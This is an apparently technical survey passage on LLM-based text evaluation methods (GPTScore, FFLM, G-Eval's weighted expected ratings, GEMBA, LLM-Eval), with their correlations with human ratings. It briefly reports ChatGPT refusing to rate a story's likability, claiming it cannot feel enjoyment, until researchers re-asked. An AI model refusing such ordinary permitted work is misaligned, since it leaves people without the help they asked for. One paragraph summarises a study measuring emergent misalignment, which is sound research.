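*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested whether probability can separate correct answers from incorrect ones by accepting every answer above a log-probability cut-off and rejecting the rest. Accuracy rose quickly as the cut-off approached −2.5, so very improbable answers were mostly wrong. It fell markedly above −1.0, because a strict cut-off rejects the many correct answers that are only moderately probable. The paper concludes that probability works as a minimum threshold for removing bad outputs but works poorly as a quantity to maximise. GPTScore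 treats it as a quantity to maximise, since it ranks more probable texts higher.

Probability also affects ratings that a model gives when asked. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, defined likelihood bias as the tendency to overrate probable sentences and underrate improbable ones. They measured it in three steps:

1. Compute the log probability of each output, given the input and a description of the task.
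2. Subtract the human rating from the model's rating, after putting both on the same scale.
3. Take the rank correlation between these two quantities over the whole dataset.

A result of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model overrates texts exactly in order of their probability. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B scored grammatical error corrections and sentences written from structured data, using G-Eval's weighted average. On the data-to-text sentences, the overall bias was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. GPT-3.5's bias on these sentences was 0.43 for relevance and 0.40 for data coverage (whether the sentence includes all the facts), but 0.26 for fluency.

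Ohi and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that fluency is a property of the sentence itself, as its probability largely is, while relevance and coverage depend on the input. Text structure is a partial exception, because it is also a property of the sentence itself but GPT-3.5's bias for it was 0.36. The likelihood score is the log probability of the whole sentence, which falls with length, so part of the measured bias may be a preference for shorter sentences. OpenAI did not supply the probabilities for GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's. GPT-3.5's larger bias is therefore towards text to which Llama 2 gives a high probability.

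To reduce the bias, they put the eight most biased cases in the prompt, each with its human score. This cut overall bias on data-to-text from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2 and from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5. It also raised GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings from 0.48 to 0.58.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found a similar effect in models that judge the output of other models. Judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose tokens have a high average probability, whether or not they had written it. Some of a model's apparent preference for its own writing may therefore be a preference for familiar wording.

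Both studies concern models that give ratings, where probability is one influence among several. A text-probability metric's score is the probability itself, with no separate judgement to correct it. In Fu and colleagues' averages on SummEval, consistency has a higher correlation than fluency, even though one would expect such a metric to do best on fluency and worst on aspects that depend on the source. A likely reason is that SummEval's summaries copy heavily from the articles, and copied wording is both probable given the article and nearly always true to it.

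### Changes in probability as a test of faithfulness

One way around the problem is to ask how much the probability changes when the model sees more text. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, built a metric called FFLM on three such changes:

- **Effect of the article on the summary.** This is the log probability of the summary's tokens with the article in view, minus their log probability without it.
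- **Effect of the summary on the article.** This is the same difference for the article's tokens, with and without the summary in view.
- **Effect of a preview.** This is the log probability of the summary given the article, minus its log probability when the model has seen the summary itself as well as the article. A faithful summary gains little from the preview, because the article already supports it.

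In the match example, suppose that "two" and "three" each have a probability of 0.2 without the article. The article moves "two" to 0.4 and "three" to 0.1, so the log probability changes by +0.69 for the true number and −0.69 for the false one. Taking the difference removes the effect of how common each word is. If a preview raises both probabilities to 0.8, the preview effect is −0.69 for "two" and −2.08 for "three", so the false number again has the lower value.

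Jia and colleagues average each change over the tokens, with weights that depend on each token's probability, and combine the three averages in proportions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. They ran the metric, FFLM, on LLaMA 7B, which has had no instruction training. FFLM's rank correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings was 0.469, compared with 0.262 for BARTScore and 0.350 for a ChatGPT prompt whose results they took from an earlier paper. On the XSum half of QAGS, the correlation was 0.271 for FFLM and 0.097 for BARTScore. ChatGPT did slightly better than FFLM on another set of XSum summaries, with 0.270 against 0.253.

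The preview effect contributed most to FFLM's performance. Alone it reached 0.463 on SummEval, while the effect of the article on the summary reached only 0.205, below BARTScore, so subtracting out how common the words are was not enough by itself. On the freer XSum summaries the parts complemented each other, and FFLM's 0.271 was well above the preview effect's 0.180. DeltaScore, which Gao and colleagues place in the same family, applies a related idea to stories. It alters a story in a way that should damage one aspect and measures how far the probability drops.

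### Text probability against prompted ratings

Jia and colleagues also asked the same 7-billion-parameter models directly about faithfulness, and kept the best result from several published prompts for each dataset. On SummEval, LLaMA's rank correlation was 0.115 when prompted and 0.469 with FFLM. For Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the correlations were 0.119 and 0.472. A model's probabilities can evidently contain information about faithfulness that the model can't give as an answer.

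*The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models* (Leiter, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which participants explored prompts and ways of extracting scores for translations and summaries. Pradhan and Todi used the competition's summarisation data to compare text probability with prompted ratings, and found that prompted ratings did better, especially with larger models and those with better reasoning. Together with Jia and colleagues' results, this suggests that text probability suits small models, and that its advantage shrinks as models get better at answering questions.

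A more recent comparison, in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025), falls between these two. GPTScore, used as a baseline, had an average rank correlation of 0.30 on SummEval, while G-Eval reached 0.27 with Mistral 7B and 0.32 with Llama 3 8B. GPTScore's correlation for fluency was 0.38, higher than that of any method run on those two models, but its correlation for relevance was 0.22, lower than most. The work on likelihood bias would predict this pattern.

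On HANNA, a set of stories with human ratings, GPTScore averaged 0.18 and G-Eval 0.33 or 0.38. GPTScore did worst on complexity, at 0.08, as one might expect of a metric that gives predictable text higher scores. But it reached 0.25 on surprise, the same as G-Eval with Mistral 7B. This may be because a surprising plot can still be told in ordinary sentences.

### Text probability in 2025 and 2026

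Text probability is now mostly a baseline or a starting point for new designs. Lai and colleagues object that a left-to-right model scores each token from what comes before it, so the first words of a text get the least context. In the match example, "Rain" has a probability of 0.2 partly because a summary of that article could begin in many ways. "Rain" would be much easier to guess if the model could see the rest of the sentence.

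The metric DiffScore runs on LLaDA, a model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. DiffScore hides a random share of the tokens, averages the log probabilities that the model assigns to the correct ones, and repeats this with different shares. The score mainly reflects local fluency when few tokens are hidden and overall coherence when most are.

On 2019 data for translation into English from seven languages, the average Kendall's τ was as follows.

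| Metric | Average τ |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.219 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.306 |
| GPTScore with GPT-2 Large | 0.312 |
| BARTScore | 0.342 |
| BERTScore | 0.343 |
| DiffScore | 0.345 |
| DiffScore, fine-tuned on news summaries | 0.356 |

Lai and colleagues read these results as support for scoring with context on both sides. The lead over GPTScore is weak evidence, because LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and the GPT-2 model has 774 million. The lead over BERTScore is 0.002 without fine-tuning. G-Eval's scores range from 0.12 for Finnish to 0.52 for Russian, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign of instability. But all seven of its values are multiples of 0.02, unlike those of the other metrics, which suggests that the sample for each language was small and that some of the variation may be noise.

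GPT-2 is a typical backbone for GPTScore in recent papers. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which covers Indian languages, describes GPTScore as running on models such as FLAN-T5, while its prompted ratings come from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and other recent models. Such comparisons are hard to avoid while providers withhold probabilities, but they don't separate the effect of the scoring protocol from the effect of the backbone's age.

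The name is also used for other methods. *ChartDiff* (2026), a benchmark in which models describe the differences between two charts, reports a "GPT Score" and cites Fu and colleagues for it, but the score is a rating that GPT-5.4 gives in response to a grading prompt. It correlated with human ratings on 300 summaries (Pearson 0.91), which is evidence for prompted ratings but doesn't test scoring by text probability.

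## Scoring by an expected rating: G-Eval

GPTScore uses the probability of a text as a measure of its quality. G-Eval has the model rate the text on a short scale and uses only the probabilities of the possible ratings. An unexpected word lowers a GPTScore directly, but it lowers a G-Eval score only if it makes low ratings more likely. However, Ohi and colleagues found that ratings obtained in this way are still biased toward probable sentences.

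### The coherence prompt

To score the coherence of a news summary, Liu and colleagues give the model a prompt in five parts:

1. A task introduction. The model will see one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric.
2. The criteria. Coherence, on a scale of 1 to 5, is "the collective quality of all sentences". A passage borrowed from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation contests, adds that a summary should build from sentence to sentence.
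3. Evaluation steps that the model wrote.
4. The article and the summary.
5. A form headed "scores ONLY", which ends with "Coherence:" and leaves the model to fill in the number.

To get the evaluation steps, Liu and colleagues gave the model the first two parts and the line "Evaluation Steps:", and let it continue. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: read the article and find its main topic and key points, check that the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.

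G-Eval calls this auto chain-of-thought. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model works through the particular case before it answers. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps before it has seen any article and uses the same steps for every summary, and the form has no space for the result of each step. The steps therefore work more like a longer set of instructions than like reasoning.

The steps can also change what the prompt measures. The coherence steps include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval counts as part of relevance, so the coherence score may include some relevance. Some steps in the paper contain errors. One printing of the coherence steps gives a scale of 1 to 10 but makes 5 the highest mark. The steps for the engagingness of a dialogue reply end with a request for a brief explanation, which the form then rules out.

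### From ratings to a score

The simplest score would be the number that the model writes on the form. Liu and colleagues describe two problems with it. On some tasks one number, such as 3, dominates the ratings, so they hardly vary and may correlate poorly with human ones. Models also usually answer in whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie. G-Eval therefore averages the possible ratings, each weighted by its probability:

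score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the ratings the prompt allows, and p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model outputs sᵢ. The table gives invented probabilities for two summaries.

| Rating | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Most probable rating | 3 | 3 |
| Expected rating | 3.17 | 2.71 |

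For summary A the sum is 0.02 + 0.20 + 1.80 + 1.00 + 0.15 = 3.17. Both summaries would get a 3 if the model filled in the form, but when the rating isn't 3, A is more likely to get a 4 and B a 2. The average doesn't show how certain the model is. A summary that is sure to get a 3 and one that is equally likely to get a 2 or a 4 both score 3.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a summary of a football story. In the article, Paul Merson restarts a row with Andros Townsend after Townsend comes on with seven minutes left. The summary says that Merson came on. Its expected rating for coherence is 2.59, although a factual error should strictly count against consistency rather than coherence. The summary otherwise copies the article almost word for word, so most of its tokens are probably very predictable. The mistake would therefore affect only a few of the terms GPTScore adds up, whereas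 in G-Eval one mistake can shift the probabilities of all five ratings.

GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues averaged 20 sampled answers instead. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1 so that the model would give each rating in proportion to its probability. Scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four aspects this way takes 128,000 answers.

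An average of 20 sampled answers ranks summaries reliably only when their scores are far apart. For summaries A and B, this average would typically miss the true value by about 0.16. Their scores are 0.46 apart, so A would come out ahead nearly every time. If the scores were only 0.1 apart, the order would be wrong about 30% of the time.

### What each part added on SummEval

The table shows rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) with the human ratings in SummEval, computed within each article and then averaged. The values are from the May 2023 version of the paper.

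| Version of G-Eval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, complete | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4, no probability weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.438 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4, no evaluation steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.403 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| text-davinci-003, complete | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| text-davinci-003, no probability weighting | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 0.346 |

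Two of the printed averages are wrong. The four scores for the complete GPT-4 version average 0.523, not 0.514, and those for text-davinci-003 average 0.409, not 0.401. The averages for the reduced versions are correct. Weighting and evaluation steps therefore each added about 0.02 with GPT-4, which is still a small gain but slightly larger than the one calculated from the published averages.

The evaluation steps added 0.052 on fluency, more than half of their total gain, and between 0.009 and 0.018 on each of the other three aspects. The fluency gain is the hardest to verify. Chiang and Lee found that the GPT-4 outputs Liu and colleagues released for fluency came from the prompt without evaluation steps, while those for the other three aspects came from the prompt with them.

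Weighting helped text-davinci-003 about three times as much as GPT-4. One reason may be that the probabilities were exact for text-davinci-003 but estimated from 20 answers for GPT-4. The unweighted scores may also have been computed differently for the two models, since the paper doesn't explain how it turned GPT-4's 20 answers into a single whole number.

The trained metric UniEval scored 0.575 on coherence and 0.449 on fluency, close behind G-Eval with GPT-4. G-Eval's lead was larger on consistency, where UniEval scored 0.446, and largest on relevance, where UniEval scored 0.426. With text-davinci-003, G-Eval did not beat GPTScore on average.

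### Whether ties inflate Kendall's τ

Liu and colleagues attribute the higher τ of GPT-4's unweighted ratings to the many ties among whole-number ratings, but their results support only part of this explanation.

| Kendall's τ on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, weighted | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4, whole numbers | 0.472 | 0.459 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
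| text-davinci-003, weighted | 0.335 | 0.318 | 0.347 | 0.293 |
| text-davinci-003, whole numbers | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.323 | 0.288 |

Whole-number scores raised τ on every aspect for GPT-4 but lowered it on three of the four for text-davinci-003, so ties don't always inflate τ.

For τ-b, one can work out when they do. Suppose first that the human ratings have no ties. Let τ be the value before rounding, f the share of pairs that rounding turns into ties, and a the value of τ among those pairs alone, which is the share in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. After rounding, τ-b becomes

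(τ − a × f) / √(1 − f)

This is higher than before whenever a is below τ / (1 + √(1 − f)). If τ is 0.42, close to G-Eval's average, and rounding ties half of the pairs, the threshold for a is about 0.25, which corresponds to getting 62% of the close pairs right. Rounding can therefore raise τ-b even when it discards useful information, in the form of decimals that order the close pairs better than chance, and to that extent Liu and colleagues are right.

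Ties in the human ratings also lower τ-b for a metric with decimals, because it will almost always put one summary ahead of another even when people gave both the same score. If a share h of the pairs tie in the human ratings, the τ-b of a metric that never ties cannot exceed √(1 − h), even if it orders every other pair correctly. If the tie ratios that Gao and colleagues report for SummEval are shares of this kind, the highest possible τ-b for such a metric is 0.57 for consistency and 0.95 for coherence.

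A metric avoids this ceiling if it gives equal scores to the summaries that people also score equally. Consistency has the most human ties, and it is the only aspect on which whole-number scores raised τ for both models. Some of the rise therefore probably reflects real agreement with people that two summaries are equally good. Gao and colleagues also found that measures based on Kendall's τ were among the least sensitive to how fine-grained a metric's scores are. Spearman's ρ is more sensitive, which may partly explain why weighting looks better on it.

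### Results on Topical-Chat

For dialogue, the prompt contains the conversation, the fact the reply should use, and the reply. The criteria for engagingness describe three levels, from a generic, dull reply to one that is very interesting or presents an interesting fact. The table gives the two coefficients that Liu and colleagues report for each aspect.

| Aspect | UniEval | G-Eval, text-davinci-003 | G-Eval, GPT-4 |
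|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.455, 0.330 | 0.532, 0.539 | 0.549, 0.565 |
| Coherence | 0.602, 0.455 | 0.519, 0.544 | 0.594, 0.605 |
| Engagingness | 0.573, 0.430 | 0.660, 0.691 | 0.627, 0.631 |
| Groundedness | 0.577, 0.453 | 0.586, 0.567 | 0.531, 0.551 |
| Average | 0.552, 0.417 | 0.574, 0.585 | 0.575, 0.588 |

The original table's column headings are r and ρ, but its caption lists Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. The headings are probably right, because Liu and colleagues write in the text that they calculated Pearson and Spearman correlations.

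The comparison with UniEval is still in some doubt. UniEval's second number is between 73% and 79% of its first on every aspect, similar to the ratio of its τ to its ρ on SummEval. G-Eval's two numbers are within about 5% of each other, as r and ρ often are. The UniEval column may therefore contain ρ and τ, while the G-Eval columns contain r and ρ. If so, G-Eval leads in average ρ by 0.588 to 0.552, not 0.588 to 0.417. This can't be confirmed from the numbers alone, because unevenly spread scores can also push r and ρ apart.

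### Chiang and Lee's re-examination

Chiang and Lee tested which features of G-Eval made its ratings agree with people's. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, partly because few people had access to GPT-4 at the time, and averaged 20 answers per score in their main experiments. They first ran the G-Eval prompt with and without evaluation steps. Then, without the steps, they replaced the "score only" form with a question such as "How coherent is the summary?" and let the model reply freely. Another prompt asked for a rating followed by an explanation, and a fourth asked for an analysis followed by a rating. The table shows Pearson's r with the human ratings over all 1,600 SummEval summaries.

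| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Open question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The evaluation steps helped on coherence, consistency and relevance but hurt on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. For fluency, though, Kendall's τ within each article rose from 0.177 without the steps to 0.203 with them. On Topical-Chat the steps changed r by no more than 0.025, except for groundedness, where they lowered it from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee explain these results by saying that the steps often only paraphrase the criteria.

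The open question did much better than the form on every SummEval aspect except relevance, even though the model still mostly replied with a single number. Chiang and Lee conclude that the kind of reply a prompt allows matters more than the reply the model gives. The request was also worded differently in the two prompts, so the improvement could come from the wording rather than the freedom to reply at length.

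An explanation written after the rating can't influence it, because the model generates its answer from left to right. Asking for an explanation still gave better results than the bare form on all four aspects. Chiang and Lee suggest that when the prompt asks for an explanation, the model tends to give a rating that is easier to explain, but they didn't test this.

Asking for an analysis before the rating gave the best result for coherence, 0.635, compared with the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from the GPT-4 outputs released by Liu and colleagues. It also improved the results on Topical-Chat, most of all for groundedness, where r rose from 0.311 with G-Eval's prompt to 0.725. That comparison is doubtful. Chiang and Lee calculated r both over the pooled replies and within each conversation, but the two tables list the same four values for this prompt and different values for every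 other one. If the repeated values are the within-conversation ones, the matching figure for G-Eval's prompt is 0.685 and the gain is 0.04.

G-Eval's prompt was also more sensitive to sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.3, with five answers per score, its r for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356, while the r for analysis before rating fell from 0.635 to 0.589. A drop is expected because a low temperature makes the model choose its most probable answer more often. The sampled answers then vary less, and their average loses much of the information that weighting should add.

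The gap between G-Eval's published correlations and those that Chiang and Lee calculated from the released GPT-4 outputs depends on the aspect.

| Kendall's τ, GPT-4 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in May 2023 | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.433 |
| Recalculated from released outputs | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 |

The differences are small for every aspect except fluency, where the recalculated value is higher. Fluency was also the aspect with a faulty prompt. The released version used a scale of 1 to 3, while SummEval's human raters used a scale of 1 to 5 and different criteria. Chiang and Lee wrote a new prompt to match the human instructions. They found that the mismatched one significantly lowered r when the model had to analyse a summary before rating it, probably because the analysis made the model follow the wrong criteria more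 closely.

### Explaining before rating

By contrast, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* that a model's agreement with human ratings fell slightly when it gave reasons before its score. They had an earlier version of gpt-3.5-turbo rate short machine-written stories from 0 to 100, using 200 story openings with five continuations each. The model's reasons were mostly negative and similar from story to story. They think the model then scored its own reasons more than the story, which made the scores lower and closer together.

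The size of the fall depends on the comparison. Chen and colleagues ran the default prompt both with sampling and with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. For the prompt that asked for reasons, they sampled five answers and averaged the scores.

| Prompt | Decoding | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Greedy | 0.499 | 0.517 |
| Score only | Sampling | 0.476 | 0.490 |
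| Score only, with criteria for five levels | Greedy | 0.461 | 0.484 |
| Reasons, then score | Sampling, average of five | 0.472 | 0.508 |

With reasons, ρ was 0.027 lower than in the greedy version. Compared with the sampled version, ρ was 0.004 lower and r was 0.018 higher. Averaging five answers may account for some of that, if the sampled default used only one. The experiment is weak evidence that reasons do harm and better evidence that they don't always help, since there was nothing like the rise from 0.344 to 0.635 that Chiang and Lee found for coherence.

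The two studies differ in task, scale and model version, so both could be right. SummEval's summaries differ visibly in quality, so analyses of them can differ too. Chen and colleagues describe their stories as generally poor, and analyses that list the same faults for every story can't help rank them.

A much larger study found a small benefit from discussion. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini grade 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. It used the grades of the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, which run from 1* (lowest) to 4* (highest). The framework's administrators had destroyed the grades of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's grades with the average for the department that submitted each article.

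They compared three ways of getting a score, each with five calls per article. A standard prompt allowed up to 1,000 tokens of output, and the model often discussed the article before grading it. A short prompt asked for the grade alone. The third method used the short prompt and averaged the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities, as G-Eval does with text-davinci-003. The short prompt's grades correlated less well with the departmental averages than the standard prompt's did, but slightly better once weighted.

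So discussion helped when the score was the grade that the model wrote, and weighting made up for the lack of discussion with less computation. The study used one model, one kind of text and an indirect measure of quality, so it doesn't settle the question for summaries. Thelwall and Yang also didn't weight the grades that followed a discussion. Weighting them may add little, because after a discussion that argues for a 3, the model will tend to give any other grade little probability. The grades would then vary mostly from one discussion to another, and the way to measure that uncertainty is to sample several discussions and average their grades, as Chiang and Lee did with 20.

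### Expected ratings in 2025 and 2026

Thelwall and Yang describe how to calculate an expected rating from a commercial model's output. The provider returned only the five most probable tokens at each position. The model sometimes wrote "Score:" before the grade, so their program first had to find the grade's position. In one example, the probabilities there were 0.9968 for "3", 0.0032 for "2" and 0.00005 for "4". The program ignored tokens that weren't grades, gave the missing grade a probability of 0, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and returned an expected grade of 2.997. Five calls with the same prompt didn't always return the same probabilities, and for one article the expected grade varied between 3.08 and 3.18.

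The weighted grades had the highest correlation of any method in 24 of the 34 subject areas, which account for 98% of the articles. The other 10 areas were smaller, and many were in the arts and humanities. The probabilities also closely matched how often the model gave each grade in other calls. This supports G-Eval's use of repeated answers as a substitute for probabilities.

Asking the model for the probabilities directly worked much worse. Thelwall and Yang had it estimate the percentage chance of each grade, and in the health and life sciences more than half of its replies were the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. For articles with that list, over 90% of the grades the model actually gave were 3*. Jia and colleagues similarly found that, for faithfulness, a model's probabilities were more informative than its direct answers.

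Researchers also use the name G-Eval for methods that keep the weighted average but drop other parts of the protocol. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi et al., 2025) describes a system that writes product reviews in a user's style and revises them after criticism from a second model. Its "G-Eval" score is the average of 20 ratings from 0 to 4 by Gemma-3-27B-Instruct, sampled at a temperature of 1. The prompt has no model-written evaluation steps, and it asks for a comparison with the user's real review, so the metric is no longer reference-free. Gemma's weights are also open, so one can read the rating probabilities directly, without sampling.

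On Yelp reviews, the system scored 0.543, compared with 0.496 for the best earlier method. These scores are apparently the ratings divided by 4. Maram and colleagues average such scores over 2,500 test users, so the noise from 20 samples hardly affects the comparison. Whole-number ratings might have worked almost as well, since ties between individual texts matter much less in an average that large.

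Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, uses expected ratings to measure emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful text can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and each score is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their token probabilities. Saxena prefers this to the most probable number because it takes the judge's uncertainty into account. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

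Fixed cut-offs require scores to mean the same thing for every answer, whereas a rank correlation requires only the right order. Thelwall and Yang recommend using their scores to rank articles, not to estimate the grades experts would give, because the model uses a narrower range than the experts and has a different average. Using the expected rating can also change which answers fall below a cut-off. Suppose answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, and the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 20 and 0.4 to a score of 50. The expected rating is 32, so the answer doesn't count as misaligned, even though its most probable score is 20.

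## Asking for a rating directly: Likert and 0-100 scales

A direct rating is a number or label that the model writes and a program extracts. G-Eval averages such ratings. Many other metrics use a single rating, which takes one call and works even when the provider withholds token probabilities.

A Likert scale has few enough levels for the prompt to describe each one. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but no prompt describes a hundred levels, so the difference between a 73 and a 78 is left to the model. Named quality classes replace the numbers with labels such as "Most meaning preserved, minor issues". Converting the labels to the numbers 0 to 4, as GEMBA does, treats the steps between neighbouring labels as equal.

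### GEMBA's four prompts

GEMBA's basic prompt names the two languages and asks for a score on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means no meaning survived and 100 means perfect meaning and grammar. It then gives the source sentence, the human reference if there is one, and the translation. Another prompt uses the same scale but also describes two levels in between. The star prompt asks for one to five stars and describes each level, and the class prompt asks for one of five labels.

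Kocmi and Federmann ran each prompt with and without a reference on the 2022 WMT data, which cover English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. Each language pair has about 2,000 sentences from news, social media, conversations and online shops. The table shows GPT-4's results. Accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that the metric ranks in the same order as the human annotators. Kendall's τ measures agreement with the annotators on single translations, averaged over the three language pairs.

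| Prompt | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without | τ with reference | τ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100, ends described | 89.8% | 87.6% | 0.366 | 0.374 |
| 0–100, stages described | 88.7% | 89.1% | 0.389 | 0.402 |
| One to five stars | 91.2% | 89.1% | 0.353 | 0.359 |
| Five labels | 89.1% | 91.2% | 0.254 | 0.336 |

Kocmi and Federmann conclude that the least constrained prompt, the basic 0–100 one, performs best. GPT-4's accuracies don't support this, since the star prompt with a reference and the label prompt without one both did better. The differences are small, though, because the printed accuracies fit a total of 274 system pairs, which puts 91.2% only four pairs ahead of 89.8%. All eight versions beat the best trained metric, MetricX XXL, at 85.0%.

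The prompt mattered more for single translations. The label prompt with a reference had the lowest τ, and the 0–100 prompt with described stages and no reference had the highest, level with MetricX XXL's 0.402. On average, GPT-4's judgments of single translations were slightly better without a reference under all four prompts. The exception was English–German, where the reference helped with every prompt except the label one.

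### Few values and many ties

GPT-4 used very few of the 101 whole numbers on a 0–100 scale. With the basic prompt and a reference, almost 99% of its scores were multiples of 5, and 90, 95 and 100 made up 83% of the total. Without a reference, about 60% of its scores were 95.

The chance that two no-reference scores drawn at random are equal is the sum of the squares of these shares, or about 41%. On a five-point scale, the chance would be only 20% if the model gave every mark equally often, so the longer scale produced more ties than an evenly used five-point scale would.

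Describing the intermediate stages helped somewhat. Without a reference, the share of 95s fell to 49% and the chance of a tie to 32%, while τ rose from 0.374 to 0.402. Kocmi and Federmann suspect that ties lower τ for single translations. That would fit this result, but the extra description may also have improved the judgements.

Ties matter much less when ranking whole systems. A better system gets a 95 more often than a worse one, so their averages over thousands of sentences still differ, and no two systems tied.

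Prompt writers also try to stop models from giving top marks too freely. The SummEval prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tells the model to give 4 or below for even a minor flaw. The same study also reverses the direction of the scale and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, which tests whether a model follows the descriptions or simply tends to write 4. A model that follows the descriptions should reverse its marks too.

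### Giving the model the human questionnaire

Chiang and Lee compared models with human raters on stories written from 200 prompts on a Reddit writing forum. Each prompt had one story by a person and one by GPT-2. Three English teachers and several models answered four questions about each story on a scale from 1 to 5, such as "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?"

The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the human-written stories.

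| Rater | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.27 |

Chiang and Lee report that text-davinci-003 rated the human-written stories clearly higher, as the teachers did. Its rating gaps were statistically significant, but its likability gap was only an eighth of the teachers'. ChatGPT's gaps were much closer to the teachers', except for grammaticality. One teacher disagreed with ChatGPT's grammaticality ratings because the model counted punctuation mistakes as grammatical errors.

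Agreement on individual stories was weaker. Kendall's τ between text-davinci-003 and the teachers' average rating was between 0.12 and 0.22 for grammaticality, cohesiveness and likability, and about 0.4 for relevance. Chiang and Lee suggest that relevance is easier to judge because the rater only has to check whether the story uses the content of the prompt.

ChatGPT sometimes refused to rate likability on the grounds that it can't feel enjoyment, and Chiang and Lee then asked again until it gave a number. It also tended to rate violent or rude stories low on likability, probably because of its safety training, so likability scores from such a model partly measure how polite a story is.

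The second test used news titles in which an attack program had replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier, which often produces odd sentences. The teachers gave the original titles 4.55 for fluency and the altered ones between 2.16 and 3.01, depending on the attack. ChatGPT gave the originals 4.32 and the altered ones between 2.12 and 3.71. It agreed with the teachers on which attack damaged fluency least, but it scored that attack's titles higher than they did, both for fluency and for preserved meaning (3.71 against 3.02). As a check, Chiang and Lee showed ChatGPT pairs of identical titles, and it always gave them 5 for preserved meaning.

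The models were also much cheaper. A teacher cost $140 for 200 stories, while the best GPT-3.5 model available through OpenAI's API cost less than $5.

### Several aspects in one answer

LLM-Eval's prompt first describes the output format, with an entry and a score range for each aspect, and then gives the conversation and the reply. The model writes all the scores in one answer, so an earlier score could influence a later one. Lin and Chen did not compare this design with a separate call for each aspect.

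On data from DSTC10, a 2021 dialogue technology competition, LLM-Eval with Claude v1.3 had an average rank correlation of 0.378 with human ratings, while the best competition entry reached 0.310. Adding a reference reply lowered LLM-Eval's average slightly, to 0.369. On ConvAI2, a set of casual conversations, a reference reduced Pearson's r from 0.593 to 0.431. A good reply in casual conversation can differ completely from the reference, so a model that compares the two may penalise it unfairly.

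Sampling also made the ratings worse. On the parts of the data with ratings for all four aspects, the average correlation was 0.384 when Claude always took its most probable next token and 0.328 when it sampled. Lin and Chen think sampling makes the answers less focused. A simpler explanation is that a single sampled rating includes random error, which G-Eval reduces by averaging 20 sampled ratings.

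### Shorter and longer scales

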